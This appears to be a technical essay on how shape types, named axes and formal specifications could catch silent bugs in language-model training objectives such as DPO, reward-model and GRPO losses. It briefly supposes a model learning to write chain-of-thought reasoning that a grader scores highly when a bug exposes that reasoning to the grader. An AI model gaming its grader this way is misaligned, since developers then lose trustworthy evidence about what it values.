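# Typed and formally specified training objectives: which implementation bugs could they prevent?

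## What is a training objective, and how can its code differ from it?

A training objective is the quantity that a machine-learning model is trained to increase or decrease. Developers first write it as a mathematical formula, either a *loss*, which training lowers, or a *reward*, which training raises. They then write code to compute it. The optimiser, the routine that adjusts the model's parameters, uses only the numbers this code produces, so if the code differs from the formula, the model learns from what the code computes.

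Many coding mistakes crash the program, so programmers notice and fix them quickly. A *silent bug* gives wrong results with no crash or warning. An *objective bug* makes the code optimise something other than the written objective. Objective bugs are often silent, and they can produce a fluent, working model that was trained toward something nobody chose.

Research on programming languages offers several ways to prevent such bugs: checks on the shapes and axes of arrays, types that record what a number means, probabilistic programming languages that define random sampling exactly, losses generated from logical specifications, and proofs that a computer checks. How much any of them could help depends on the form of the objectives and on how their code goes wrong in practice.

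### Preference training, formula by formula

Preference training is the usual way of making a language model's answers more helpful and safer. Annotators compare two answers because people find that easier than writing an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model's answer was "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and included advice to check a recent source. A *preference pair* is a prompt with two answers, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected.

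From many such pairs developers fit a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ (the winner) to $y_l$ (the loser), and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters $\phi$ to lower the average, over all pairs, of

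$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2 and the Zuma answer 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the loss. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can determine only the differences between rewards.

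Next comes reinforcement learning. The language model in training is now the *policy* $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability it gives to answer $y$. A frozen model, usually a copy of the policy from before this stage, serves as the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training raises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

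$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over answers that the policy generates. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those same answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they become more different. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized, and the whole second term is called the *KL penalty*. The penalty is included because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was trained on. Without it, the policy will find bad answers that the reward model scores highly.

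Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 this way, subtracting $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward of each sampled answer. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of language-model training, still uses reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, with a further penalty that grows linearly with answer length. The code must give each added term the correct sign and scale.

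Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their starting point is that, for any reward $r$, the policy that maximises reward minus KL penalty has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one, and it is far too expensive to compute. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_r(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss. Write $h(y)$ for the *log-ratio* of an answer: the logarithm of its probability under the policy, minus the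 logarithm of its probability under the reference policy. It measures how much more, or less, likely the policy has made that answer than the reference policy did. Training then lowers, on average over the pairs,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)$$

The difference in square brackets is the *margin*.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one. The policy then gives the preferred answer about 7.4 times its reference probability and the rejected answer about 0.37 times. The margin is $2 - (-1) = 3$. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 0.3, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.3) \approx -\log 0.574 \approx 0.554$. A run normally starts with a loss of $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.693, because the policy and reference policy are identical and the margin is zero. If the code swaps the two answers by mistake, the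 margin becomes −3 and the loss rises to about 0.854.

The swap changes the gradient, the direction in which the optimiser moves the parameters. In the derivation by Rafailov and colleagues, each pair gets a larger weight the more wrongly the policy ranks the two answers. This policy already ranks them correctly, so correct code would push it further toward the preferred answer with weight 0.426 (times $\beta$). The swapped code pushes it toward the rejected answer with a larger weight, 0.574, because the correct ranking counts as wrong under the swap.

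### What people want, what they write down, what they run

People decide what they want from the model, express it as a written objective (the formulas above), and then implement that objective in code. They can make a mistake in writing the objective or in implementing it, and the two kinds of mistake have different remedies.

A *specification error* occurs when the written objective itself poorly states what people want. Some specification error is unavoidable. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that a reward model is always a proxy for the preferences behind it. People also disagree about what they prefer. When Ziegler and colleagues had labellers pick the best of four summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with the hired labellers 46% of the time and with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Their summarisation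 models, trained on 60,000 such judgements, became what they call "smart copiers", which copy whole sentences from the source and skip the irrelevant opening. The labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. Correct code could produce this result, because the objective was to write summaries that labellers would choose.

Types and proofs act mainly between the second layer and the third, where they can help make the code match the formula, but the formula itself can be wrong. The same GPT-2 paper prints the loss for the reward model as the average of $\log\big(e^{r(x,y_b)}/\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}\big)$, where $y_b$ is the answer the labeller chose. With two options instead of four, this is the Bradley–Terry formula without its minus sign. Minimizing it as printed would teach the reward model to give the chosen answer the lowest score.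 The real code evidently had the sign right, since people preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. Human readers supply the minus sign without noticing, but code proved to match the printed formula exactly would have trained the reward model backwards.

Not every mismatch between formula and code is a bug. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. Code that adds 100 to every reward may cause numerical problems, but it doesn't change the optimal policy.

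Code that implements the wrong loss can still match a published method. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal, 2024) compares published preference losses and shows that removing the two reference-policy terms from DPO leaves the core of another method, CPO. The paper puts an upper bound of 4.3 billion on the number of DPO variants definable in its framework. A reviewer can't tell from the code alone whether a difference is a mistake or deliberate, so someone has to state the intended loss separately.

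A bug in a training objective is relevant to alignment when it changes what the model learns to value or weakens people's evidence about what it values. A flipped sign changed the values of one GPT-2 model, which learned to write the text its labellers liked least. A bug that shows the grader a chain of thought the developers meant to hide from it weakens the evidence, because the model may learn to write reasoning that the grader scores highly.

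Many serious bugs are neither. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026), which describes the system Amazon uses to validate language-model training, reports a run in which rounding in a 16-bit number format discarded the optimiser's updates. In one step, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed kept their old value, yet the loss looked normal. Such a bug mostly produces a weaker model, but it can also make the model less safe if the lost updates were meant to teach it to refuse dangerous requests.

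### Types, checks and specifications

A *type* is a label on a value that limits which operations a program may apply to it. In a language with suitable types, trying to add a date to a price fails instead of producing a meaningless result. A *static check* finds the mistake by analyzing the code before it runs, while a *run-time check* finds it during execution. The static check uses no GPU time and can cover branches that a short trial run would never reach, but it can use only the code and its annotations. The run-time check can use the actual values, but it catches the mistake only if execution reaches that line, which may be days into a long training job.

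Ordinary training code has very little of this. Its values are *tensors*, which are arrays of numbers. A tensor's *shape* lists its size along each dimension, or *axis*. A batch of rewards, a batch of losses and a batch of log-probabilities are all tensors, and the library will add or subtract any of them if their shapes match.

A *specification* is a precise statement of what the code must compute, written separately from the code. It can be as simple as a type ("this argument is a reward") or as ambitious as a theorem about a training step. A crash is wrong in any program, but *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) explains that silent bugs have no such universal criterion, because the correct output depends on the particular function, its inputs and the context of the call. Identifying silent bugs therefore requires specifying what is correct in each case.

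### How common silent bugs are

The largest body of evidence concerns deep-learning frameworks, the general libraries people use to build and train models. *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,000 bugs for which developers merged fixes between 2018 and 2021, 250 each from TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and DL4J. Two of the researchers independently labelled each bug's cause and symptom and settled disagreements with a third. Of the 1,000 bugs, 514 caused crashes, 188 prevented installation, and 243 gave wrong results without a crash. Of those 243, 154 appeared at the training stage.

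Of the 122 tensor shape bugs in the sample, 39 were silent. In one of them, PyTorch padded an image along the wrong dimensions and continued with the wrong values. *Understanding Bugs in Multi-Language Deep Learning Frameworks* (2023) classifies 1,497 bugs from three frameworks. The types it found include errors in gradients and loss functions that return incorrect values.

*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) gives a stricter count. Three reviewers went through 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, the high-level interface to TensorFlow, and kept only those that were real, reproducible, fixed and silent, which left 77, or 6.6%. This is consistent with the 24.3% because the denominators differ. Many of the 1,168 reports were user mistakes or failures that nobody could reproduce.

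Silent bugs seem to make up a larger share in the newer libraries built for large language models. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Foundation Cracks*, examined 313 bug fixes from 2024. Bugs that gave wrong results without a crash accounted for 36.5% of the 230 fixes in Hugging Face's Transformers library and 43.4% of the 83 in vLLM, a library for running trained models. The team also ran the libraries' own test suites, 7,748 test functions after filtering, against these bugs, and the tests missed most of them. In about 42% of the misses, the tests lacked the input that would have triggered the fault. In 32%, no test exercised the relevant code, and in 26%, a test ran the faulty code but its criterion for a correct result was too weak.

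Two studies examined bugs in software that large training runs depend on. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) studied 308 resolved bugs in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, which spread a model over many GPUs. Incorrect results were among the three most frequent symptoms, along with crashes and failed builds. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the compiler that rewrites PyTorch programs to make them faster. Of 296 high-priority PyTorch bug reports from the year to April 2025, 57 (19.2%) were about silently wrong output from the compiler, almost as many as were about compiler crashes. In a benchmark of bugs that silently produce wrong output, five state-of-the-art testing tools together detected 33.8%.

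The most recent figure, which is also the highest, comes from Wen and colleagues, who checked five language models on three training frameworks in September and October 2026 and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. The models were new, and few people had trained with their layers and data formats before, so one would expect more problems than in settled code.

None of these numbers is a rate of objective bugs, because "wrong results without a crash" also includes faulty exports, wrong predictions from a correctly trained model and many other problems. All the studies count only bugs that somebody noticed, so the true share of silent bugs is probably higher than the reported one, by an amount that can't be measured this way.

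*torchtest2* (2026) presents a tool that tests PyTorch models before training, and its evaluation includes two small collections of real bugs. The tool could not catch six of the nine silent bugs in the first collection or 15 of the 18 in the second, because they were in the training loop, the data pipeline, the distributed machinery or the framework rather than in the model. This is some evidence that the code around the model, which includes the training objective, is a place to look for bugs.

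### Why a falling loss is weak evidence

A smoothly falling loss curve shows only that the optimiser is lowering whatever the code computes, though most engineers look at it first and tend to be reassured by it. In the swapped DPO example, the policy starts equal to the reference policy, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.693 whether or not the answers are swapped. The optimiser then lowers the loss in both cases, by making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones if the code is correct, and less likely if the answers are swapped. If the swap happened while loading the data, the share of pairs that the policy ranks "correctly", which is usually tracked alongside the loss, also rises in both cases.

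Wen and colleagues describe a loader for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, that transposed a matrix (exchanged its rows and columns) in each of the model's 32 expert subnetworks. The matrices were square, so transposing them did not change their shape, and no shape check caught the error. Training began at a loss of 17.08, instead of the 1.48 that a correct load gives. The loss then fell, and the run passed the checks for stable training. Of the 32 silent problems in their study, at least 16 were in runs that passed those checks. Whole-run checks were the first to find only one of the 32, while comparisons of single parts with a trusted reference were the first to find 29.

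Anyone who knew to expect a loss of 1.48 would have stopped at 17.08. The absolute value of the loss is real evidence when the target is known, but the slope of the curve is very little evidence. Even absolute values can mislead. In an example from Tambon and colleagues, a user trained a toy classifier in Keras to zero loss and 100% accuracy, then saved it and immediately reloaded it. The program then reported 50% accuracy but still a loss of zero.

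### Eight classes of error

Sorting mistakes by what goes wrong is useful because a tool that prevents one kind may be useless against another. Some mistakes belong to more than one class. For example, the transposed matrices in gpt-oss-20b are both an axis error and a file-loading error.

- *Shape or axis.* The code combines tensors along the wrong dimensions. One of the bugs that *torchtest2* could not reach was an accuracy computed on mismatched shapes. If 100 predictions stand in a column and 100 labels in a row, a tensor library will stretch both into a 100-by-100 grid without complaint, and the "accuracy" becomes an average over 10,000 comparisons, nearly all of them between unrelated items.

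- *Meaning or sign.* The shapes are right and a value plays the wrong role: the rejected answer stands where the preferred one belongs, or the code minimises a reward.

- *Gradient.* The loss comes out right and its derivative comes out wrong. When Wen and colleagues split DeepSeek-V4-Flash over eight GPUs, certain weights received eight times their proper gradient, because the code added up across the GPUs a quantity that it had already added up.

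- *Averaging.* Each token has the right loss and the wrong weight. Take one batch of 10 tokens and one of 1,000, average within each, then average the two results: every token in the short batch now counts 100 times as much as a token in the long one. Jiang and colleagues cite faulty gradient accumulation, the practice of adding up several small batches before each update, as an error that silently harmed training across several language-model libraries for years.

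- *Forbidden information.* The objective depends on something it should ignore. Imagine a reward model that receives, along with each answer, the name of the system that wrote it. It can learn to reward the name.

- *Data and masks.* The right formula meets the wrong tokens. A *loss mask* marks which tokens the loss should count. Wen and colleagues found a mask for GLM-5.3-Flash that skipped the end-of-reply token, and the model therefore got no training in when to stop. Among the Colossal-AI bugs that Yu and colleagues describe is a loader that kept serving the same prompts over and over.

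- *Execution.* The source code is correct and the machine computes something else. A bug in the PyTorch compiler kept OLMo, an open language model, from converging in training, as Li and colleagues recount. *Ekka* (2026), a study of silent errors in software that serves language models, includes a running sum in a 16-bit format that piled up rounding errors until the model's outputs no longer matched those of the original implementation. Hardware can be at fault too: Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, study chip faults that escape the system's own error detection and can corrupt gradients.

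- *Specification error.* The code is faithful, the machine is sound, and the written objective is a poor statement of what people want. The copying summarisers belong here. A type checker would have passed them, and so would a proof.

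## What can checks on tensor shapes and named axes catch?

Most shape errors crash the program, so a short trial run will find them. But about a third of the tensor shape bugs that Chen and colleagues counted were silent. A common cause of silent shape errors is *broadcasting*, in which a tensor library stretches one array to fit another.

### How broadcasting turns three errors into nine

Broadcasting lets a programmer subtract one number from a million others without writing a loop. The library puts 1s in front of the shorter shape until both shapes have the same length, then compares them axis by axis. Two sizes are compatible if they are equal or if one of them is 1, and the library repeats the entries along an axis of size 1 to match the other size.

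Suppose a reward model has learned to predict the three rewards 1, 0 and 2 perfectly. The data loader supplies the true rewards as a flat list of shape (3). The model's last layer returns one row per answer, so the predictions form a column of shape (3, 1). Subtracting one from the other should give three zeros. Under the rule, however, the flat list becomes a row of shape (1, 3), and the row and the column both stretch to (3, 3):

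$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&-1&1\\1&0&2\\-1&-2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The squares add up to 12, so the mean squared error is 12/9, or 1.33, for a model that made no error at all.

Training on this number does real damage. For any predictions $p_1, p_2, p_3$, the average over the table works out to

$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_i (p_i - 1)^2 + \frac{2}{3}$$

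where 1 is the mean of the true rewards and 2/3 is their variance. Nothing in this expression depends on which reward belongs to which answer. The optimiser lowers it by moving every prediction to 1. The loss falls smoothly from 1.33 to 0.67, and the reward model ends up giving every answer the same score.

The same mistake can happen in DPO. If the log-ratios of 64 preferred answers form a row and those of the 64 rejected answers form a column, the code makes 4,096 comparisons, and only 64 of them are between two answers to the same prompt. The derivation doesn't justify the other 4,032, because the term $Z(x)$ cancels only within a prompt. The bug is hard to notice because the loss still starts at 0.693 and falls. The policy also probably learns something close to what its developers wanted, since training pushes the probability of preferred answers up and that of rejected answers down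 either way.

### Checking shapes while the program runs

jaxtyping, a Python library by Patrick Kidger, lets programmers write the expected shape next to each function argument. Despite its name it works with PyTorch as well as JAX. An annotated version of the reward error looks like this:

```python
@jaxtyped(typechecker=beartype)
def reward_error(
    predicted: Float[Tensor, "batch"],
    target: Float[Tensor, "batch"],
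) -> Float[Tensor, ""]:
    return ((target - predicted) ** 2).mean()
```

Each time the program calls this function, a run-time type checker (here beartype) compares the arrays with their annotations. The checker sets `batch` to the size of the first axis with that name, and every later `batch` in the same call must have the same size. The column of predictions has two axes where the annotation allows one, so the call stops with an error instead of returning 1.33.

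Only the annotations on the inputs catch this error. The output is a single number whether the function averaged three differences or nine, so the return annotation would pass in both cases. If the programmer created the column inside the function, after the inputs had been checked, jaxtyping would miss the error unless someone added a check at that line.

A second limit is that an axis name such as `batch` stands for a size. If an array annotated `"query key"` has 128 entries along both axes, it still passes the check when transposed. A test that gives every axis a different size catches that mistake, as long as the code lets the sizes differ.

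### Checking shapes before the program runs

A static checker has to work with tensor sizes whose values are unknown. Pyrefly, Meta's type checker for Python, gained experimental support for this in 2026, and its developers explained the design in Pyrefly's *Talk* at that year's PyCon US conference.

Sizes in Pyrefly can be numbers, symbols or arithmetic on symbols. For example, joining a tensor with $A$ rows to one with $B$ rows gives a tensor with $A + B$ rows. To decide whether two sizes are equal, the checker simplifies both expressions with fixed rules and compares the results symbol by symbol. Pyrefly's documentation page *Shape Types* gives the example of $(H-1)\times 2+2$, which simplifies to $H \times 2$. The checker never calls a solver to find a value that makes an equation true, such as the $X$ in $13 = X + 6$. The developers say that their procedure works well in practice, but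 they don't claim that it settles every equation.

The checker also needs to know what each operation does to a shape. An ordinary signature is enough for matrix multiplication, where an $n \times k$ matrix and a $k \times m$ matrix give an $n \times m$ matrix. But PyTorch has thousands of operations, and for many of them a signature becomes unwieldy. Pyrefly's developers describe these with short programs in a small subset of Python, which compute the output shape from the input shape without using the tensor's data. Pyrefly's *Tensor Shapes* gives one for NumPy's `expand_dims`, which inserts an axis of size 1 at a chosen position and is one way to turn a flat list of rewards into a column.

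When the checker can't work out a size, it uses `Any`, which is compatible with everything. This lets programmers add shapes to an existing program gradually. It also means that an unknown size turns off the check in the code that follows, without any warning there.

Here is the DPO loss with Pyrefly's annotations:

```python
from __future__ import annotations
from torch import Tensor
from torch.nn.functional import logsigmoid
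from shape_extensions import IntVar

def dpo_loss[B: IntVar](
    policy_chosen: Tensor[[B]],
    policy_rejected: Tensor[[B]],
    ref_chosen: Tensor[[B]],
    ref_rejected: Tensor[[B]],
    beta: float,
) -> Tensor[[B]]:
    h_chosen = policy_chosen - ref_chosen
    h_rejected = policy_rejected - ref_rejected
    return -logsigmoid(beta * (h_chosen - h_rejected))
```

`B` stands for the number of preference pairs, and each argument holds one log-probability per pair. Passing a column, `Tensor[[B, 1]]`, is a type error. A column created inside the function also causes a type error, because the result would have shape `[[B, B]]` instead of the `[[B]]` declared in the signature. This second error is caught only because the function returns one loss per pair. Loss functions commonly return the average over the batch, which has the same shape whether it is taken over 64 comparisons or 4,096.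 A programmer can keep both checks by averaging in a separate step.

### What happened on real models

Pyrefly's developers first annotated nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's small teaching implementation of GPT-2, whose comments already gave the shapes. They then ported a range of other open-source models, mostly with AI agents, which usually needed one or two tries. They report high coverage and little need to suppress false errors. This is good evidence that shape types can describe ordinary PyTorch models. It is weaker evidence that they catch bugs, because the talk gives no count of errors found. The ported code also only defines models, and many bugs in training objectives are in the code around the model.

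The checker can't track every shape. It loses the shapes in a list of layers whose sizes depend on their position in the list, and the programmer restores them afterwards with an annotation. A size also loses its symbol when it passes through a plain Python integer. The checker can't verify some true equations between sizes either. Multi-head attention splits a dimension $D$ into $N$ heads of size $D // N$ (division that discards the remainder), and joining them gives $N \times (D // N)$. This equals $D$ only if $N$ divides $D$; with $D = 10$ and $N = 3$, it is 9. The checker can't assume divisibility, so the Pyrefly documentation recommends suppressing the error and explaining why in a comment.

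The same documentation lists data-dependent token counts as a reason to leave a shape unknown. Code for preference objectives creates such counts whenever it uses a mask to keep the answer tokens and drop the prompt, which leaves the checker little to compare from that point on.

In *Dimspector*, a student project, Rousell and Muna-McQuay built a static shape checker for PyTorch and ran into a similar problem when they tried it on a small image classifier. The checker inferred every shape in the model, but it failed in the training loop. Each batch was a slice of the data whose position depended on the loop counter, which the checker couldn't evaluate, so it couldn't infer the shape of the batch or of anything computed from it, including the loss.

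Rousell and Muna-McQuay's checker did catch one bug that comparing actual sizes would miss. In attention, each token being processed (a query) gets a score against each token it can look at (a key). The function added a table of position biases with axes (key, query) to a table of scores with axes (query, key). When the queries and keys come from the same text, there are equal numbers of each, so the addition runs without an error but gives wrong scores. The checker treats two symbols as equal only if they are the same symbol, so it reported the mismatch without running the code. This rule also causes a false alarm whenever a programmer uses two symbols for one size, but that seems acceptable because the remedy is a clearer annotation.

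### Earlier analysers and an attempt with Lean

Static shape checking for deep learning is older than Pyrefly. *CheckedShapes*, a student report by Pock, Taruno and Xu from the University of Washington, reviews several tools. Pythia analyses a whole TensorFlow program through a large set of logical rules. PyTea follows each path through a PyTorch program, collects the conditions under which no shape error occurs, and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver. PyTea unrolls every loop, so it can't handle loops without a known bound. ShapeFlow runs a TensorFlow program on shapes alone before the real computation starts.

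Pock and colleagues tried to do better by translating PyTorch code into Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant. Lean has *dependent types*, which can contain values, so a tensor's type can include its shape. They hoped Lean's type checker would then accept or reject each operation, but it rejected even correct matrix multiplications.

The trouble came from operations that accept any number of axes. PyTorch multiplies two stacks of matrices by matching all the leading axes and multiplying along the last two. Written as a type, the rule requires the first shape to be $v$ followed by $[m, n]$ and the second to be $v$ followed by $[n, d]$, for some list $v$ and some sizes $m$, $n$ and $d$. Given the shapes [3, 2, 4] and [3, 4, 5], a person can see that $v$ is [3], but Lean's type checker doesn't search for $v$. The students then changed the rule to require a proof for each multiplication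 that a suitable $v$ exists, and tried to generate the proofs automatically. Lean's main proof-search tool failed on a [2, 3] matrix times a [3, 4] matrix, where $v$ is the empty list, even after they supplied the one fact it needed.

Pock and colleagues concluded that shapes should be checked by analysing the whole program, as Pythia does, and that a type system is the wrong tool. Pyrefly is fairly strong evidence against their claim about type systems. Its shape programs run forwards, without search. Given [3, 2, 4], for example, a program can remove the last two entries and inspect what remains. The Lean attempt failed because of how it posed the problem, and Pock and colleagues themselves say that a purpose-built procedure for matching shapes could work in any language.

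The revised rule printed in their report contains a small error, which shows that specifications can have bugs too. It gives the second shape as $[m, d]$ instead of $[n, d]$. Taken literally, it would reject a 2-by-3 matrix times a 3-by-4 matrix and accept a 2-by-3 times a 2-by-4.

### Giving each axis a name

Even with symbols for sizes, an axis is still only a position: first, second, last. In 2021 David Chiang, Alexander Rush and Boaz Barak proposed a *named tensor notation* in which every axis has a name and the order of the axes has no meaning. A table of 32 answers with 128 tokens each belongs to

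$$\mathbb{R}^{\mathsf{batch}[32] \times \mathsf{token}[128]}$$

and exchanging the two names leaves this set unchanged. An operation that works along one axis carries its name, as in $\mathrm{softmax}_{\mathsf{token}}$. Arithmetic pairs up axes that have the same name.

In this notation the three-by-three table can't arise by accident. The true rewards and the predictions each have one axis, `batch`, so subtracting them gives three zeros. If the model's output keeps an extra axis of size 1, called `score` for instance, the result is a column of three zeros, which has the same average. Anyone who wants all nine differences has to rename one of the `batch` axes first.

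PyTorch added named tensors as a prototype in 2019. Unlike the notation, PyTorch's operations still match axes by position, from the right, and then check that the names agree. Automatic differentiation, which computes the gradients, ignores the names. The feature was still a prototype in 2025.

Other projects went further. xarray, a Python library that scientists use for data such as climate records, matches axes by name in all its arithmetic. Haliax, from Stanford, does the same for JAX, and its developers have trained language models with it. Both libraries find a wrong name only when the line containing it runs. Dex, an experimental language from researchers at Google, makes each axis a separate type, so the compiler can reject a program that uses one axis's index on another.

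### The square matrices of gpt-oss-20b

The faulty loader for gpt-oss-20b, which transposed 32 square matrices and raised the starting loss from 1.48 to 17.08, is a good test of what names add. Each matrix was the *down projection* of one expert subnetwork, which converts the expert's internal values back into the form that the rest of the model uses. Transposing

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}$$

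changes its product with the vector (1, 0) from (1, 3) to (1, 2), and both results have two entries. Wen and colleagues found the cause by reading the conversion code, and a comparison of one training step with the model's own reference code confirmed it.

Pyrefly's symbols wouldn't have helped much. A programmer could declare the matrix as `[[Inner, Model]]`, but a tensor that the program reads from a file has an unknown shape, or at best a shape with two equal numbers as its dimensions.

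With named axes, the matrix would have an axis `inner` and an axis `model`, and the multiplication would sum over `inner` regardless of its position. Code could then transpose the matrix any number of times without changing the result. But a checkpoint usually stores numbers and a shape without axis names, so the loader has to add the names. If the programmer believes that the first axis in the file is `inner` when it is `model`, the names are wrong and the loss is 17.08 again. Names would therefore have prevented this bug if the mistake was a stray transposition in the code, but not if it was a wrong belief about the file format. Even in the second case, the belief would be visible in one line, which a reviewer could compare with the format's documentation.

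### A missing ratio per token

A 2026 bug in TRL, Hugging Face's library for preference training and reinforcement learning, is closer to the objective. It was in the code for GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to each prompt and scores each one relative to the others.

Generating answers is slow, so GRPO code often takes several optimiser steps on the same batch. After the first step, the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, is no longer quite the *old policy* $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that generated the answers. The frozen reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a third model, which is there only for the KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, estimates the penalty for each token $o_t$ as

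$$\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t)}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t)}{\pi_\theta(o_t)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t)}{\pi_\theta(o_t)} - 1\right)$$

with every probability conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The bracket is a standard estimate of the KL divergence from a single token. The fraction in front, the *importance ratio*, corrects for the fact that the old policy chose the token. An average over the old policy's choices weights each token by $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which cancels the denominator and leaves an average over the current policy, as the definition of the penalty requires. No other denominator cancels in this way. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, the part of TRL's documentation that covers published methods, gives the same formula with the same denominator.

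*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug in TRL that occurred when the ratio setting was "sequence". The code multiplied every token's estimate by one ratio for the whole answer. Bajaj reports that the loss fell and the rewards rose as usual, and that nobody noticed the bug until a contributor compared the code with DeepSeek's report.

Bajaj's formulas need correcting, though. They have the reference policy in the denominator, where DeepSeek and TRL's documentation have the old policy. They also give the sequence-level ratio as the arithmetic mean of the token ratios. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, TRL averages the logarithms of the ratios, which gives the geometric mean.

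A two-token answer shows how much these differences matter. Suppose the old policy gave the tokens probabilities 0.1 and 0.4, the current policy gives them 0.2 and 0.2, and the reference policy gives them 0.6 and 0.3. The importance ratios are then 2 and 0.5, and the brackets are about 0.90 and 0.09.

| Weight on each token's bracket | Average penalty per token |
|---|---|
| Its own ratio to the old policy (*DeepSeek-V3.2*) | 0.93 |
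| Geometric mean of the ratios (the TRL bug) | 0.50 |
| Ordinary average of the ratios (the bug as Bajaj describes it) | 0.62 |
| Its own ratio to the reference policy (the correct formula according to Bajaj) | 0.18 |

In this example the bug nearly halves the penalty. A programmer who repaired the code from Bajaj's formula would make it worse.

The sequence-level weight that TRL used matches neither a KL penalty defined token by token nor one defined on whole answers. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), which studies the whole-answer penalty in language-model training, notes that the per-token weight gives an unbiased gradient for the token-by-token penalty. A sequence-level weight could be defended as meant for the whole-answer penalty, but the ratio for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios, and TRL used their geometric mean.

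The bug probably affected few runs. Bajaj counts every GRPO run with the sequence-level ratio as affected, but the KL penalty also had to be on. In the documentation from around TRL version 1.6.0, the defaults are no KL penalty, no importance correction to that penalty, and a per-token ratio, so a user had to change all three settings to trigger the bug. By about version 1.10.0, the correction was on by default, so a user had to change only the other two. TRL's suggested settings for GSPO, the method that introduced the sequence-level ratio, also turn the KL penalty off.

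### Would an annotation have flagged it?

Whether a shape check catches this bug depends on how the code stores the sequence-level ratio. For $B$ answers of $T$ tokens, the KL estimates have shape $(B, T)$. TRL and EasyDeL, another training library, both store the ratio as a column of shape $(B, 1)$, and EasyDeL's code adds the second axis explicitly. When the code multiplies the ratio by the KL estimates, broadcasting expands the column across the tokens without raising an error. If the code had required a ratio of shape $(B, T)$ there, Pyrefly could have reported the mismatch before the run, and jaxtyping would have reported it at the first batch with answers longer than one token.

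But the annotation has to be in the right place. In TRL, the same variable holds a $(B, T)$ table under the token setting and a column under the sequence setting, and the main part of the GRPO loss can use either. An accurate annotation on the variable would therefore allow both shapes and catch nothing. The strict annotation belongs only on the KL correction, perhaps as a small function with two $(B, T)$ inputs. Much of the benefit comes from having to decide which shape this step needs, since a programmer who writes that function has already noticed that it needs a ratio per token.

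If the code instead stored the ratio as a flat list of shape $(B)$, PyTorch would align it with the token axis and crash, even without annotations, unless $B$ and $T$ were equal or one of them was 1. A library that matches axes by name would align the list with `batch` and multiply without an error. Named axes prevent misalignment but not unintended broadcasts. To prevent those, the function has to declare that its input must have a `token` axis.

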